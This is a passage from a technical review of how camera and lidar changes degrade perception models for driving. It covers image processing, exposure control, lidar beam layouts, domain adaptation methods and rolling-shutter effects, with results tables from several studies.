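The size of the pixel values might explain part of this. A white pixel has the value 255 in 8-bit data, 1,023 in 10-bit data and 65,535 in 16-bit data. Unless software rescales the data, a 10-bit image is four times too bright for a model trained on 8-bit images. Camera makers know about this problem. *Inference Preprocessing*, a page of FLIR's camera manual, lists the bit depth, mean and scale of the training images among the settings for running a network on the camera.

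Liu and colleagues don't state how they scaled their inputs, and neither obvious possibility fits all the scores. If they left the values unscaled, going from 10 to 16 bits would multiply every value by 64. That should do far more damage than the fourfold increase from 8 to 10 bits, yet it lowered the score by only 7 points. If they rescaled everything to the same range, the 8-bit and 10-bit pictures would differ only by rounding, at most about one five-hundredth of the range. Rounding matters in deep shadow, where their example of an 8-bit picture barely shows a parked car, but a 16-point loss for the monochrome model would still be surprising. They interpret the scores as evidence that the network uses the number of levels as a signal. A retest with explicitly rescaled inputs could show whether this or a simple mismatch of scale explains the losses. Until then, the table is weak evidence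 about precision alone.

The matched 8-bit RGB model's score of 0.375 is also oddly low, since the same data gave 0.800 after demosaicing. Demosaicing only recombines values that the sensor has already recorded, so the information was there and the network failed to learn from it. A poor score after retraining therefore doesn't prove that information was lost. At 10 and 16 bits, demosaicing brought no significant gain.

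### A new tone curve and a bad exposure

Tone curves gave the clearest example of a mismatch between training and test images. Models trained and tested on images with the same tone-curve exponent were about equally accurate, whatever the exponent. They also transferred well between exponents of 0.2 and 0.3, but poorly between 0.1 and 0.3 and between 1 and 0.3.

The contrast between the coat and the road fits this pattern. It is 0.09 at an exponent of 0.3 and 0.08 at 0.2, but only 0.05 at 0.1 and 1. However, a single edge can't explain a network's behaviour, and the overall brightness also changes.

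In a companion study, *Soft Prototyping Camera Designs for Car Detection*, Liu, Lian and colleagues (2019) trained a separate network for each kind of processing. Networks trained on the unprocessed mosaic did about as well in daytime as networks trained on finished pictures, and two very different tone-curve rules gave the same accuracy. The pictures look completely different to a person, but the detector can evidently work with many kinds of processing if it was trained on the kind it will receive.

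Liu and colleagues compared three ways to set a camera's exposure. Centre-weighted exposure is based on the part of the view ahead of the car. Bracketing merges three captures with different exposure times. Global exposure avoids overexposing the brightest part of the whole frame, which is often the sky, and so leaves the street dark.

| Tested on | Trained on bracketing | Trained on centre-weighted | Trained on global |
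|---|---|---|---|
| Bracketing | 0.776 | 0.773 | 0.778 |
| Centre-weighted | 0.784 | 0.793 | 0.773 |
| Global | 0.692 | 0.706 | 0.712 |

Every model lost accuracy on the globally exposed pictures, including the one trained on them, which did well on pictures with better exposure. Most of the loss therefore probably comes from missing information, because the sensor collected too little light from cars in the shade.

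The companion study measured the loss by the distance at which AP for cars falls to 0.5. In bright scenes, an exposure of 0.12 milliseconds gave a distance of about 140 metres. An exposure a hundred times longer reduced it to 125 metres, and one ten times shorter reduced it to 100 metres. In dark scenes, an exposure of 12 milliseconds gave about 130 metres, while the wrong exposures gave 35 metres or less.

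Some of the worst failures occurred in scenes too rare to affect the average. In one simulated scene, a shiny white car stood in the middle of the view and a dark red one stood in the shadow of a building. The centre-weighted rule set a short exposure to suit the white car, which left the shadow noisy, and the detector missed the red car. With bracketing, the detector found it.

Pixel size also limits what retraining can achieve. Larger pixels on a sensor of fixed size mean fewer pixels per car. Even with a network trained for each pixel size, the distance at which AP reaches 0.5 fell from about 110 metres with 1.5-micrometre pixels to 55 metres with 6-micrometre pixels. Models trained on large pixels worked well on pixels half the size, but models trained on small pixels did poorly on larger ones.

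### Real datasets change the street as well

The Stanford group also trained and tested across three real datasets, and trained a model on their own simulated pictures for comparison.

| Tested on | Trained on KITTI | Trained on BDD | Trained on Cityscapes | Trained on simulation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| KITTI | 0.895 | 0.675 | 0.647 | 0.617 |
| BDD | 0.254 | 0.695 | 0.423 | 0.473 |
| Cityscapes | 0.353 | 0.661 | 0.696 | 0.586 |

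A model trained on BDD loses under 4 points when tested on Cityscapes, while one trained on Cityscapes loses 27 when tested on BDD. Liu and colleagues suggest that this is because BDD's images come from a variety of cameras, while those in Cityscapes come from a single type. If so, training on images from varied cameras could help a model tolerate new ones. But the datasets also differ in their roads, traffic and labels.

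Labels matter a great deal for KITTI, whose annotators marked only cars at least 25 pixels high. A detector trained on KITTI is therefore never taught to detect smaller cars, and it loses points on BDD and Cityscapes for each one it misses. That rule can't explain the gap between BDD and Cityscapes, because both include smaller cars. Their labels still differ, because BDD supplies boxes, whereas the group derived the Cityscapes boxes from pixel-by-pixel outlines. The BDD sample also contains more cars, 31,384 against 25,368. The camera's share of the 27 points is unknown.

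The group also calculated how similar the sets of pictures were. The scores roughly matched how well models transferred between sets, but a similarity score is the same in both directions, so it can't predict that models will transfer better in one direction than the other.

The last column supports the simulated experiments. A model trained on simulated images did nearly as well on KITTI as models trained on the other real datasets, and better on BDD than the model trained on Cityscapes. The simulated images are realistic enough for the direction of the results to be credible, but the size of the losses may not carry over to current models, which are trained on far more than 3,000 images and usually start from networks already trained on images from many cameras.

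### Fitting the picture to the detector

If a model works best with one kind of processing, engineers can retrain it for a new ISP or adjust the ISP to suit the model. Adjusting the ISP is difficult because it's hardware, and engineers can't calculate gradients through it. Gradients are the slopes a training program uses to work out which way to move each setting. *Physics vs. Learned Priors* (2022), a review of task-specific cameras, describes one workaround, which alternates between an evolutionary search over camera settings and ordinary training of the network.

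*AdaptiveISP* (Wang, Xu and colleagues, 2024) uses reinforcement learning, in which a program learns from rewards for its choices, to choose how to process a picture. The picture is demosaiced but otherwise nearly unprocessed at the start. Based on its content, a small network picks one of ten operations, such as sharpening or white balance, and sets its strength. The network then repeats this on the result, for up to five operations in all. The reward for each step is how much it reduces the error of YOLOv3, an established detector that stays unchanged throughout. An extra penalty can discourage slow operations.

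The system was trained and tested on LOD, a dataset of 2,230 real low-light photographs with 14-bit RAW data. It scored 71.4 mAP at a threshold of 0.5, compared with 55.6 for YOLOv3 on images from the camera's own ISP. Two newer detectors not used in the training also improved, one from 57.0 to 69.7 and the other from 50.3 to 74.0.

Adaptive processing accounts for only part of the 16-point gain. The nearly unprocessed pictures already scored 67.8, so about three quarters of the gain came from bypassing the camera's ISP. A fixed pipeline with carefully tuned settings reached 70.1, and choosing the operations separately for each picture added another 1.3 points.

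Wang and colleagues also sorted part of the test set by the pipeline that AdaptiveISP selected and then swapped the pipelines. They conclude that different scenes need different pipelines, but at a threshold of 0.5, using the wrong one of the three lowered the score by at most a point. The study's closest data to driving were 141 street pictures from a smartphone. On these, AdaptiveISP scored 70.1 and a rival method that adjusts only the settings scored 70.9, though AdaptiveISP did slightly better on stricter measures.

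When speed didn't matter, it sharpened or blurred every picture, applied tone mapping and removed colour, but never used noise reduction. It tended to remove colour first from noisy pictures, since much of the noise was in the colour. Noise reduction was also the slowest operation, at 10 milliseconds, so a detector's ISP could save time by leaving it out. But this result comes from one noise-reduction method and one detector.

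Won, Yang and colleagues (2026) simplify the search in *POS-ISP*. Their system settles on one sequence of operations for the whole task, as hardware would require, and adjusts only the settings for each picture. It receives a single reward at the end of the sequence instead of one for each step, which makes training more stable. They tested it with YOLOv3 and the much newer YOLOv13 on the dark LOD pictures. The scores are mAP at a threshold of 0.5.

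| Processing | YOLOv3 | YOLOv13 |
|---|---|---|
| Camera's own ISP | 55.4 | 41.4 |
| Almost none | 67.7 | 53.8 |
| AdaptiveISP | 71.4 | 56.1 |
| POS-ISP | 72.1 | 57.9 |

The newer detector depends on the processing about as much as the older one. It's surprising that the camera's ISP ranks last, because YOLOv3 was trained on COCO, a collection of ordinary photographs. Won and colleagues attribute the result to processing designed for human viewing. The camera's JPEG files may also have discarded shadow detail that the RAW data retain, and the comparison doesn't distinguish between these causes. When they added well-lit pictures to the test, YOLOv3's gap between almost no processing and the camera's ISP shrank from 12 points to 6.

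POS-ISP improves more on its rivals in instance segmentation, which outlines each object. On dark pictures it scored 32.1 mAP, averaged over thresholds, against 27.8 with almost no processing and 25.2 with AdaptiveISP. It chooses the settings in 1.6 milliseconds, but the sequence it chooses for detection has ten operations, and the whole process takes 83 milliseconds on a desktop graphics card. With a penalty for slow pipelines, it uses three operations and takes 1.6 milliseconds in total, and its score at the 0.5 threshold drops by 0.1 points.

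Tuning image processing for a detector can also make detection much worse. ReconfigISP, an older method that Won and colleagues included for comparison, applies the same pipeline and settings to every picture. When they trained it with YOLOv13 on a mixture of dark and well-lit pictures, it learned to brighten so strongly that the well-lit ones saturated. The score over all thresholds was 14.0, compared with 44.3 with almost no processing. Even POS-ISP made detection worse on about 12 per cent of the mixed pictures in the YOLOv3 tests.

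A detector could skip the ISP and learn from RAW data. The Stanford results suggest this works in daylight at 10 bits. But *Physics vs. Learned Priors* cites work in which learning from RAW data did worse than either a hardware ISP or a learned one, and the learned ISP helped most in low light. A RAW detector must also handle a different data format with each new sensor, a problem RAWild and UniISP are meant to solve.

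*DynamicISP* (Yoshimura, Otsuka and colleagues, 2022) adjusts the image signal processor for each video frame according to the recognition result for the previous frame. The method needs little enough computation to run on small devices. But because the detector's input depends on its own earlier output, the same street can produce different images depending on which frames came before.

### Letting the model choose the exposure

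No ISP can restore light that the sensor failed to collect, so it makes sense to control the exposure itself. The ImageNet-ES experiment of Baek and colleagues, which used 202,000 photographs of pictures on a screen, suggested that automatic exposure works badly for models. ResNet-50, a standard image classifier, classified 86.3 per cent of the original pictures correctly. Its accuracy was 32.2 per cent on photographs taken with automatic exposure, 50.2 per cent on average over 27 manual settings, and 80.1 per cent with the best manual settings. The largest model in the test still lost ten percentage points with automatic exposure.

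Further training that included ImageNet-ES photographs helped a little, raising ResNet-50's score on the test photographs from 49.6 to 55.8 per cent. Adding strong artificial distortions to ordinary training pictures, a popular way to make models more robust, gave a score of 49.1 per cent, although it helped on a benchmark of artificial distortions.

Baek, Han and colleagues (2025), in *Adaptive Camera Sensor for Vision Models*, turned the finding into a method called Lens. The camera photographs the scene with several combinations of light sensitivity, shutter speed and aperture. The model classifies every shot, and Lens keeps the one classified with the highest confidence. Lens needs no labels or retraining. Its weakness, which its developers acknowledge, is that some models assign high confidence to wrong answers.

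Lens adapts camera settings to each scene. Averaged over twelve models, it raised accuracy compared with automatic exposure from 59.8 to 85.6 per cent on the screen photographs, and from 34.2 to 59.8 per cent on ImageNet-ES Diverse, a new set of 192,000 photographs of printed pictures under six lighting conditions. The best single fixed setting scored 58.3 per cent on the printed set, so most of the gain there came from avoiding automatic exposure, and little from adapting to each scene.

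Capture time would be a problem on the road. Taking all 27 shots requires 2.41 seconds, in which a car at 50 km/h travels 33 metres. A version limited to fast shutter speeds needs 0.16 seconds, or about two metres of travel. For one small model, that version kept all of the gain on the screen set but little more than half on the printed set.

Yuan, Khodabandehlou and colleagues (2026) published a re-test in *Separating Environment and Sensor Shift from Acquisition Protocol in Physical Vision Benchmarks*. They reprinted 20 of the 1,000 source pictures behind the printed set and photographed them under five light levels in four set-ups, which differed in print size and lens zoom. Twelve model configurations then classified the photographs. The table gives their average accuracy in per cent. The last column counts a scene as correct if the model classifies it correctly at the best of the 27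 manual settings.

| Set-up | Automatic exposure | Lens | Best setting per scene |
|---|---|---|---|
| Released benchmark, same 20 pictures | 28.4 | 49.0 | 74.6 |
| Small print, wide view | 53.9 | 52.3 | 79.2 |
| Small print, zoomed | 60.9 | 59.5 | 81.3 |
| Large print, wide view | 86.3 | 85.1 | 94.7 |
| Large print, zoomed | 87.6 | 87.0 | 95.8 |

Lens beat automatic exposure by 21 points on the released photographs but lost to it by one or two points in each new set-up. With only 20 source pictures, losses that small mean little, but the disappearance of a 21-point lead is hard to explain by chance.

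Yuan and colleagues cannot determine the cause because the original team did not publish its full procedure. The released automatic exposures look dark and blurred, possibly because the small print sat on a large white page. A camera that measures the whole frame would expose for the page and leave the picture too dark, and cropping out the page would hide the cause. Print quality, lighting and the camera's own processing may also have contributed. Resolution alone probably does not explain the difference, since crops of the small prints from the wide view were nearly the same size as the released ones.

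They also photographed four real objects, scale models of a dog, a frog and two cars, under three kinds of lighting. Automatic exposure scored 62.5 per cent and Lens 51.4. For the average model, the difference is little more than one scene in twelve, so it shows only that the advantage of Lens did not reappear.

Better exposure control could still help. In the four new set-ups, the best setting for each scene beat automatic exposure by 8 to 25 points. A real controller is unlikely to reach this upper limit, because choosing the best setting requires knowing the right answer and gives each model 27 attempts to find it.

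## How much accuracy is lost when the lidar changes?

An update to a camera's software changes pixel values but leaves the pixel grid alone. A different lidar measures different points on the street. (Laser ageing and distortion during a sweep also alter point clouds, but they leave the beam layout as it was.)

### Where the beams land

The lidars used for two large driving datasets, Waymo and nuScenes, differ in how densely they scan. *LiDAR Distillation* (Wei, Wei and colleagues, 2022) lists 64 beams over 20 degrees for Waymo's main lidar and 32 beams over 40 degrees for the nuScenes lidar. If the beams were evenly spaced, about five of Waymo's would hit a car 1.5 metres high at 50 metres, but only about one of the nuScenes beams would.

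The Waymo lidar also returns about twice as many points per line as the nuScenes lidar. On the back of a car 1.8 metres wide, it returns roughly 70 points, compared with 8 for the nuScenes lidar. *Train in Germany, Test in The USA* (Wang, Chen and colleagues, 2020) reports about ten times as many points on labelled cars in Waymo's data as in nuScenes.

Lidar beams are often unevenly spaced, because manufacturers concentrate them near the horizon, where distant traffic appears. Cui, Cao and colleagues (2026), in *MR-LiDAR*, measured the effect with four roadside lidars. They mounted each in turn on the same 1.5-metre bracket while cars and bicycles passed at 10 km/h, and counted the "effective" beams, those within the target's height. An 80-beam and a 128-beam lidar gave comparable results, because their downward beams are almost identical and many of the 128-beam model's extra beams point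 above the traffic. If the 80 beams had been evenly spaced, only about a third as many would have hit the target.

Beam count can also overstate a lidar's vertical resolution. The 64 beams in the Argoverse dataset come from two stacked 32-beam lidars, and their lines nearly coincide in pairs. Wang and colleagues suspect this is why detectors do poorly on distant cars in that dataset.

The scan pattern matters because many detectors divide space into small boxes called voxels and compute features only for those that contain lidar points. If the voxels are 10 centimetres high and a car is 20 metres away, Waymo's evenly spaced lines would be 11 centimetres apart and would fill nearly every layer of voxels on the car. The nuScenes lines would be 45 centimetres apart and would fill only every fourth or fifth layer. A network trained on the nearly solid surfaces in Waymo's data would then receive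 a few separate stripes from the nuScenes lidar. Two lidars with the same number of beams can also fill different layers if their beams point at different angles.

### The same simulated street through different lidars

In *LiDAR-CS Dataset*, Fang, Zhou and colleagues (2023) changed only the lidar. Their simulator places computer models of vehicles and people into laser scans of real streets. It then samples each scene along a particular lidar's beam directions, which it recovers from a few real recordings. They produced 14,000 frames for each of six sensors, all at a height of two metres, and used half for training and half for testing.

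The table gives CenterPoint's mAP over five classes of road user. CenterPoint is a widely used detector that finds the centres of objects. The numbers in the sensor names are beam counts. Livox here is a set of six solid-state lidars, which scan in an irregular pattern without spinning.

| Tested on | Trained on 64-beam Velodyne | Trained on 40-beam ONCE | Trained on 32-beam Velodyne | Trained on 16-beam Velodyne |
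|---|---|---|---|---|
| 64-beam Velodyne | 78.0 | 77.5 | 51.2 | 17.4 |
| 40-beam ONCE | 76.9 | 77.2 | 55.1 | 26.1 |
| 32-beam Velodyne | 41.9 | 42.1 | 56.9 | 48.7 |
| 16-beam Velodyne | 27.7 | 29.3 | 43.8 | 47.6 |
| Livox | 62.2 | 61.9 | 41.8 | 20.4 |

A trained model loses 36 points when the 32-beam lidar replaces the 64-beam one. Retraining on the 32-beam data recovers 15 of them, so for this detector about two fifths of the loss comes from training mismatch. The other 21 points are lost mostly because the sparser lidar records less of each object. With 16 beams, the loss is 50 points and retraining recovers 20.

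The 40-beam ONCE lidar and the 64-beam Velodyne are nearly interchangeable. Fang and colleagues attribute this to the lidars' similar beam-angle distributions.

They also conclude that detectors trained on a sparse lidar do about as well on a dense one. This is roughly true between 32 and 64 beams but fails badly for CenterPoint between 16 and 64. The model trained on 16-beam data scored 47.6 on that data and 17.4 on 64-beam data, while a model retrained on the 64-beam data scored 78.0 there. The 60-point gap between the two models on 64-beam data is due entirely to training mismatch, because the 64-beam lidar supplied more information that the 16-beam model could not use.

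Fang and colleagues write that PointRCNN, which works directly on points instead of voxels, suffers most from a change of sensor. Their scores point the other way:

| Detector | Trained on 64, tested on 64 | Trained on 64, tested on 32 | Trained on 64, tested on 16 | Trained on 16, tested on 16 | Trained on 16, tested on 64 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PointPillars | 64.2 | 36.3 | 26.4 | 39.7 | 25.5 |
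| SECOND | 67.3 | 34.9 | 23.0 | 39.1 | 19.2 |
| PointRCNN | 41.7 | 27.6 | 21.7 | 37.5 | 33.4 |
| PV-RCNN | 72.0 | 39.9 | 27.5 | 46.3 | 17.7 |
| CenterPoint | 78.0 | 41.9 | 27.7 | 47.6 | 17.4 |

When trained on 64 beams and tested on 16, SECOND, a voxel-based detector, loses 66 per cent of its score, CenterPoint 64 per cent and PointRCNN 48 per cent. PointRCNN also loses by far the least when trained on 16 beams and tested on 64. Wang and colleagues note that it resamples every scene to a fixed number of points, which probably reduces the effect of a change in density. But PointRCNN starts from such a low score that it's still the worst of the five detectors on 16 beams after training on 64.

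### Real lidars on one roof

The simulation changes only the position of the points, but real lidars also differ in noise and in the strength they report for each reflection. Richter, Faion and colleagues included these differences in *Understanding the Domain Gap in LiDAR Object Detection Networks* (2022) by recording the same traffic with two lidar models. The Bosch researchers mounted 64-beam Hesai and 32-beam Velodyne lidars alternately on a car's roof, drove 7,800 kilometres through six European countries, and used about 13,100 frames with 432,000 labelled boxes.

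They published only relative scores for their detector, which is based on an older network called PIXOR. The scores for the four combinations follow, scaled so that the model trained on 64 beams and tested on 32 scores 100.

| Tested on | Trained on 64-beam Hesai | Trained on 32-beam Velodyne |
|---|---|---|
| 64-beam Hesai | 125 | 117 |
| 32-beam Velodyne | 100 | 106 |

Richter and colleagues distinguish two gaps in performance. The inference gap is the difference in one model's score when it is tested on data from two lidars. It was 25 per cent for the model trained on 64 beams and 11 per cent for the model trained on 32, and both models scored higher on the denser lidar. The training gap is the difference in score between two models trained on different lidars and tested on the same one. It was 7 per cent on the Hesai and 6 per cent on the Velodyne, and in both tests the model trained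 on the matching sensor scored higher.

Moving the 64-beam model to the 32-beam lidar therefore lowers its score by a fifth, and retraining recovers only about a quarter of that loss. Both the total loss and the share due to training mismatch are smaller than in LiDAR-CS, possibly in part because the Velodyne lidar on Bosch's car concentrates its beams near the horizon, while the simulated one spreads them more evenly. The detectors and object classes also differ.

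The inference gap depends on how many points land on each object. It was largest in the parts of the scene where the alternating layout gave the Hesai lidars better coverage, while the training gap was about the same everywhere. The number of points does not explain the whole loss, because the model trained on Hesai data also made poorer use of the same points. To find half of the objects in the Velodyne data, it needed an average of 98 points per object, while the model trained on Velodyne data needed 70.

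So upgrading a car to a denser lidar can improve detection even before the model is retrained. Wang and colleagues also found this across datasets. In their tests, PointRCNN trained on the sparse nuScenes data scored 68.2 on the denser Waymo data and only 40.7 on nuScenes itself. But the accuracy of the 16-beam models fell sharply in LiDAR-CS, which shows that an upgrade can also make detection worse.

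A result in *An Empirical Study of the Generalization Ability of Lidar 3D Object Detectors* (Eskandar, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) may help explain that collapse. Nine detectors trained on KITTI scans thinned from 64 beams to 16 all scored higher on the full scans than on the thinned ones. The full KITTI scans contain every line of the thinned ones, with more lines in between, but the simulated 16- and 64-beam lidars have different beam angles, so the 64-beam scan doesn't contain the 16-beam pattern the detector was trained on.

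In the harder direction, from 64 beams to 16, the nine detectors scored between 44 and 56 AP for cars and between 15 and 27 for pedestrians. Every family of detectors lost accuracy, and a version of PV-RCNN that predicts object centres did worst on cars. Taller voxels helped because fewer of them are empty when scan lines are missing. With voxels 12.5 centimetres tall, detectors gained 3 to 7 points of mAP on 16 beams.

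### Teaching a detector to expect fewer beams

A company with a large labelled archive from an old, dense lidar would like to reuse it for a cheaper one. Simply dropping beams from the archive makes its density match, but it also discards detail that could help the network during training. Wei and colleagues designed LiDAR Distillation to keep some of that benefit. It works in five steps:

1. Find the beams. The method computes each point's vertical angle and groups the angles into clusters, one per beam. Assuming even spacing would assign some points to the wrong beam and leave broken lines.

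2. Work out how many beams to keep. The two lidars may spread their beams over different angles, so the method converts the new lidar's beam count into an equivalent for the old one:

   equivalent beams = new beams × old vertical angle ÷ new vertical angle

   For a move from Waymo to nuScenes, this gives 32 × 20 ÷ 40, or 16 beams.

3. Train a "teacher" detector on the full 64-beam scans.

4. Remove half the beams and train a "student", a copy of the teacher, on the thinned scans. Besides learning from the labels, the student must imitate the teacher's internal map of the scene from above. The training penalty adds the two errors:

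   total error = detection error + difference from the teacher's map

   The second term counts only regions where the teacher suspects an object, together with some background.

5. Repeat with the student as the new teacher, from 32 beams to 16. The last round also removes half the points in each line, to match the coarser spacing of nuScenes.

The resulting detector is no slower than the original, because only the student runs in the car. Training needs no labels from the new lidar.

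Wei and colleagues tested the method by moving a detector from Waymo to nuScenes, and compared it with two methods that adapt a detector to a new dataset. One, from Wang and colleagues, rescales the cars in the training data to the average car size in the new dataset. The other, ST3D, randomly varies object sizes in training, then trains the detector on its own labels for the new data. The scores are AP for cars at an overlap threshold of 0.7, and the detector is a version of SECOND. "From above" scores compare the boxes in bird's-eye view, ignoring height.

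| Method | AP from above | AP in 3D |
|---|---|---|
| No adaptation | 32.91 | 17.24 |
| Rescaled cars | 33.23 | 18.57 |
| ST3D | 35.92 | 20.19 |
| LiDAR Distillation | 40.66 | 22.86 |
| LiDAR Distillation and ST3D | 42.04 | 24.50 |

Adding LiDAR Distillation to ST3D raised its bird's-eye-view score from 35.92 to 42.04. But the distilled model did worse on full scans from Waymo's older sensor, scoring 53.2 against the original model's 67.7, so a fleet using both sensors would need both models.

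Because the two datasets also differ in their streets and labels, Wei and colleagues isolated the effect of beam count by testing on KITTI scans with some beams removed. They used the PointPillars detector and measured 3D AP for cars of moderate difficulty. Their method raised the score from 65.9 to 70.2 with 32 beams, and from 47.5 to 59.9 with 16. At 32 beams, thinning the training data alone added only 1.1 points, so most of the gain came from the teacher. ST3D, which relied on labels generated by a detector already impaired by the missing beams, lowered the scores to 57.6 with 32 beams and 42.4 with 16.

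Filling in the new lidar's missing beams also gave lower scores than leaving its 32-beam scans unchanged. The score was 62.6 when a network added the lines and 54.6 with simple interpolation. The added points were noisy and distorted the shapes of objects.

Eskandar and colleagues got a similar benefit without a teacher by thinning randomly chosen training scans. On the 16-beam version of KITTI, this raised PV-RCNN's AP for cars from 54.1 to 71.6, close to the 72.7 of a model trained on 16-beam data. AP for pedestrians rose from 27.1 to 51.6, compared with 53.1 for the model trained on 16-beam data. They thinned the training scans in exactly the same way as the test scans, so the gain would probably be smaller with a real replacement lidar.

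### Car size or point density?

Researchers disagree about why detectors trained on one real dataset fail on another. Wang and colleagues attribute the failures to differences in car size. They point out that the best-selling vehicle in the United States was a pickup truck about five metres long, while Germany's was a Volkswagen Golf about four metres long. A lidar detects only the near sides of a car, so the detector must estimate the rest based on the cars in its training data.

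Their evidence is strong for the datasets they examined. PointRCNN trained on KITTI scored a 3D average precision of 12.3 on Waymo, against 67.9 for the same detector trained on Waymo. When they gave each detected car its true size without changing its position or rotation, the score rose to 63.0. In tests on KITTI, they also lowered how much a predicted box must overlap the true one to count as correct. Below a threshold of 0.4, detectors trained on other datasets did about as well as one trained on KITTI, which indicates that those detectors had found the cars but drawn inaccurate boxes around them.

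A change of lidar alone could hardly produce that pattern. Some of the size difference probably comes from the labels rather than from what people drive, because Waymo labels a general class of "vehicles" while the KITTI tests count only cars.

Wei and colleagues reply that point density is "the key factor", because matching it helped far more than rescaling cars did. Their comparison, however, uses only the move from Waymo to nuScenes. Wang and colleagues' main results all involve KITTI. Zhang, Lee and colleagues (2024), in *Revisiting Cross-Domain Problem for LiDAR-based 3D Object Detection*, list the average car sizes, which show why the choice of datasets matters so much:

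| Dataset | Width (m) | Length (m) | Height (m) |
|---|---|---|---|
| KITTI | 1.62 | 3.89 | 1.53 |
| nuScenes | 1.96 | 4.64 | 1.73 |
| Waymo | 2.11 | 4.80 | 1.79 |

Cars in the Waymo dataset are 30 per cent wider than those in KITTI but only 8 per cent wider than those in nuScenes. Waymo and KITTI both use 64-beam lidars, while nuScenes uses a much sparser one. This means the team that attributed the accuracy loss to car size tested that explanation on Waymo and KITTI, where lidar density varies less, while the team that attributed it to lidar density used Waymo and nuScenes, where car size varies less.

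Eskandar and colleagues tested size corrections on both moves. SECOND starts from anchors, which are template boxes of a typical car's size, and adjusts them to fit each object. The researchers tried different anchor sizes after training and kept the one that worked best on the new dataset. They also tried varying object sizes during training, as ST3D does. The scores are 3D AP for cars.

| Correction | Waymo to KITTI | Waymo to nuScenes |
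|---|---|---|
| None | 16.4 | 18.7 |
| Varied sizes in training | 41.9 | 14.1 |
| Best anchor size | 66.8 | 21.3 |

Correcting size quadruples the score on KITTI but barely changes it on nuScenes, where varying the sizes lowers the score. The anchor result is an upper limit, because the researchers chose the size using the new dataset's labels. It also reflects more than car size, because the best anchor was smaller than the original even when the new dataset had larger cars.

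Zhang and colleagues found a similar split when they scored width, length and height separately. When PV-RCNN was moved from Waymo to KITTI, it scored 13 for width, 54 for length and 73 for height. Width is also the dimension that differs most between the two datasets. From Waymo to nuScenes, all three scores were between 24 and 29, which they attribute to sparse points. SECOND and TransFusion, which uses the newer transformer design, also lost a lot of accuracy on both moves.

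Density doesn't explain the whole loss on nuScenes either. When Eskandar and colleagues trained PV-RCNN on thinned Waymo scans, its score for cars on nuScenes rose from 20.4 to 24.0. Training on nuScenes gave 37.9, so thinning closed only about a fifth of the gap. They think the lidars' different vertical angles are the harder problem. Differences in mounting, streets and labels may also contribute.

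When a company changes its lidar but keeps driving in the same cities, car sizes stay the same and the dispute largely disappears. In LiDAR-CS, which covers this case, rescaling cars had no effect because every sensor recorded the same cars. Matching the beams to those of the 32-beam lidar raised PV-RCNN's score from 39.9 to 52.3, almost the 53.5 of a model trained on that lidar. Car sizes are the first concern when a company takes the same lidar to a new country.

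### Solid-state lidars and new layouts

Most of these results come from spinning lidars, but many production cars now carry solid-state ones, which are cheaper and more compact. *CL3D* (2022) was an early attempt to adapt detectors from one kind to the other. For *CMD*, Deng, Ye and colleagues later recorded the same real traffic with a 32-beam spinning lidar, a 128-beam spinning lidar and the solid-state RoboSense M1. They mounted the sensors close together and synchronised them to within a millisecond.

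Detectors trained on the 128-beam and 32-beam spinning lidars both scored 14.3 mAP on data from the solid-state lidar, the M1, while a detector trained on the M1's own data scored 30. If beam count were the main problem, the two detectors trained on spinning lidars should have scored differently. A shortage of points can't explain the loss either, because the M1 returned more points than either spinning lidar.

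Deng and colleagues point to two other differences. The M1 scans in a zigzag that shifts points slightly sideways, and its reflection strengths follow a different distribution. Their method adjusts density and reflection strength and mixes in objects from the new sensor's data. It raised the 128-beam detector's score to 18.5, but nearly three quarters of the gap remained. ST3D lowered the detector's score to 13.

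Perception loses accuracy even when engineers use familiar spinning lidars but arrange them differently. *Domain Adaptation for Different Sensor Configurations in 3D Object Detection* (Tanaka, Tan and Yamashita, 2025) compares two vehicles from the Japanese company TIER IV. The robotaxi has a 128-beam lidar on its roof and several 16-beam lidars around it. The bus is too large and boxy for one roof lidar to cover the road beside it, so it has lidars at its front, rear and front corners. Both vehicles drove in the same region, and annotators labelled the data from both by the same rules.

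CenterPoint trained on the taxi's data scored 53.1 mAP on the bus's data, while a model trained on the bus's own data scored 62.0. Further training on a tenth of the bus's labelled data raised the taxi model to 61.8, but the gains varied widely by class. AP rose from 36.4 to 70.9 for detecting buses but only from 72.0 to 73.7 for cars, and it did not improve for pedestrians. A company that checked only cars and pedestrians would therefore have missed nearly all of the loss. The two vehicles did not record the same moments, so differences in traffic may account for part of the loss.

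This quick recovery depended on the labels. When a larger model labelled the bus's data automatically, further training lowered the score to 52.0, mainly because detection of pedestrians and bicycles got worse.

In work from October 2026, transfer between lidars is still uneven. *Robust LIDAR Sensor-to-Sensor Domain Generalization via Accumulated-Point Scene Completion* (2026) describes a method that labels every lidar point and learns from several scans combined into a denser scene. The method gives crisper object boundaries in the examples shown, but transfer to or from KITTI gets slightly worse. Other researchers train on several lidars at once, as in *Into the LidarVerse* (2026), which uses data from 32-, 64- and 128-beam sensors.

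## How much do rolling shutter, calibration drift and ageing matter?

A camera or lidar can deliver distorted data even if its position, design and software stay the same. Each measurement also depends on when the sensor took it and on stored values for where the sensor points. The sensor's parts also wear out.

### One row after another

Most cameras have a rolling shutter, which reads the image sensor row by row from top to bottom. A global shutter exposes all rows at once, but costs more and uses more power. *Minimal Solvers for Monocular Rolling Shutter Compensation under Ackermann Motion* (2017) explains that the delay between neighbouring rows in a rolling shutter is constant, so the size of the resulting distortion is easy to calculate.

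If the readout takes 20 milliseconds and a van crosses the view at 15 metres per second, the van moves 0.3 metres between the first row and the last. A van close enough to fill the height of the picture appears to lean, with its wheels 0.3 metres further along than its roof. If the van is far enough away to cover only a tenth of the rows, the lean is 3 centimetres.

The car's own turning distorts the whole picture. When the car turns at 20 degrees per second, the camera rotates by 0.4 degrees during a 20-millisecond readout. With a focal length of 2,000 pixels, a lamp post as tall as the picture then leans by 14 pixels.

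In *Let's Roll*, Hu, Datta and colleagues (2023) tested how rolling shutter affects pedestrian detection. They rendered street scenes at 32,400 frames per second and built each rolling-shutter picture from 1,080 successive frames, taking one row from each. The first frame of each sequence served as the global-shutter picture. They trained and tested two detectors on each kind of picture, with pedestrians walking at up to 2 metres per second and at ten times that speed. The strict scores again average mAP over thresholds from 0.5 to 0.95.

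| Detector and pedestrians | Global, threshold 0.5 | Rolling, threshold 0.5 | Global, strict | Rolling, strict |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| YOLOv8, walking | 0.82 | 0.82 | 0.60 | 0.44 |
| DETR, walking | 0.72 | 0.71 | 0.40 | 0.28 |
| YOLOv8, ten times faster | 0.98 | 0.99 | 0.72 | 0.59 |
| DETR, ten times faster | 0.96 | 0.98 | 0.53 | 0.48 |

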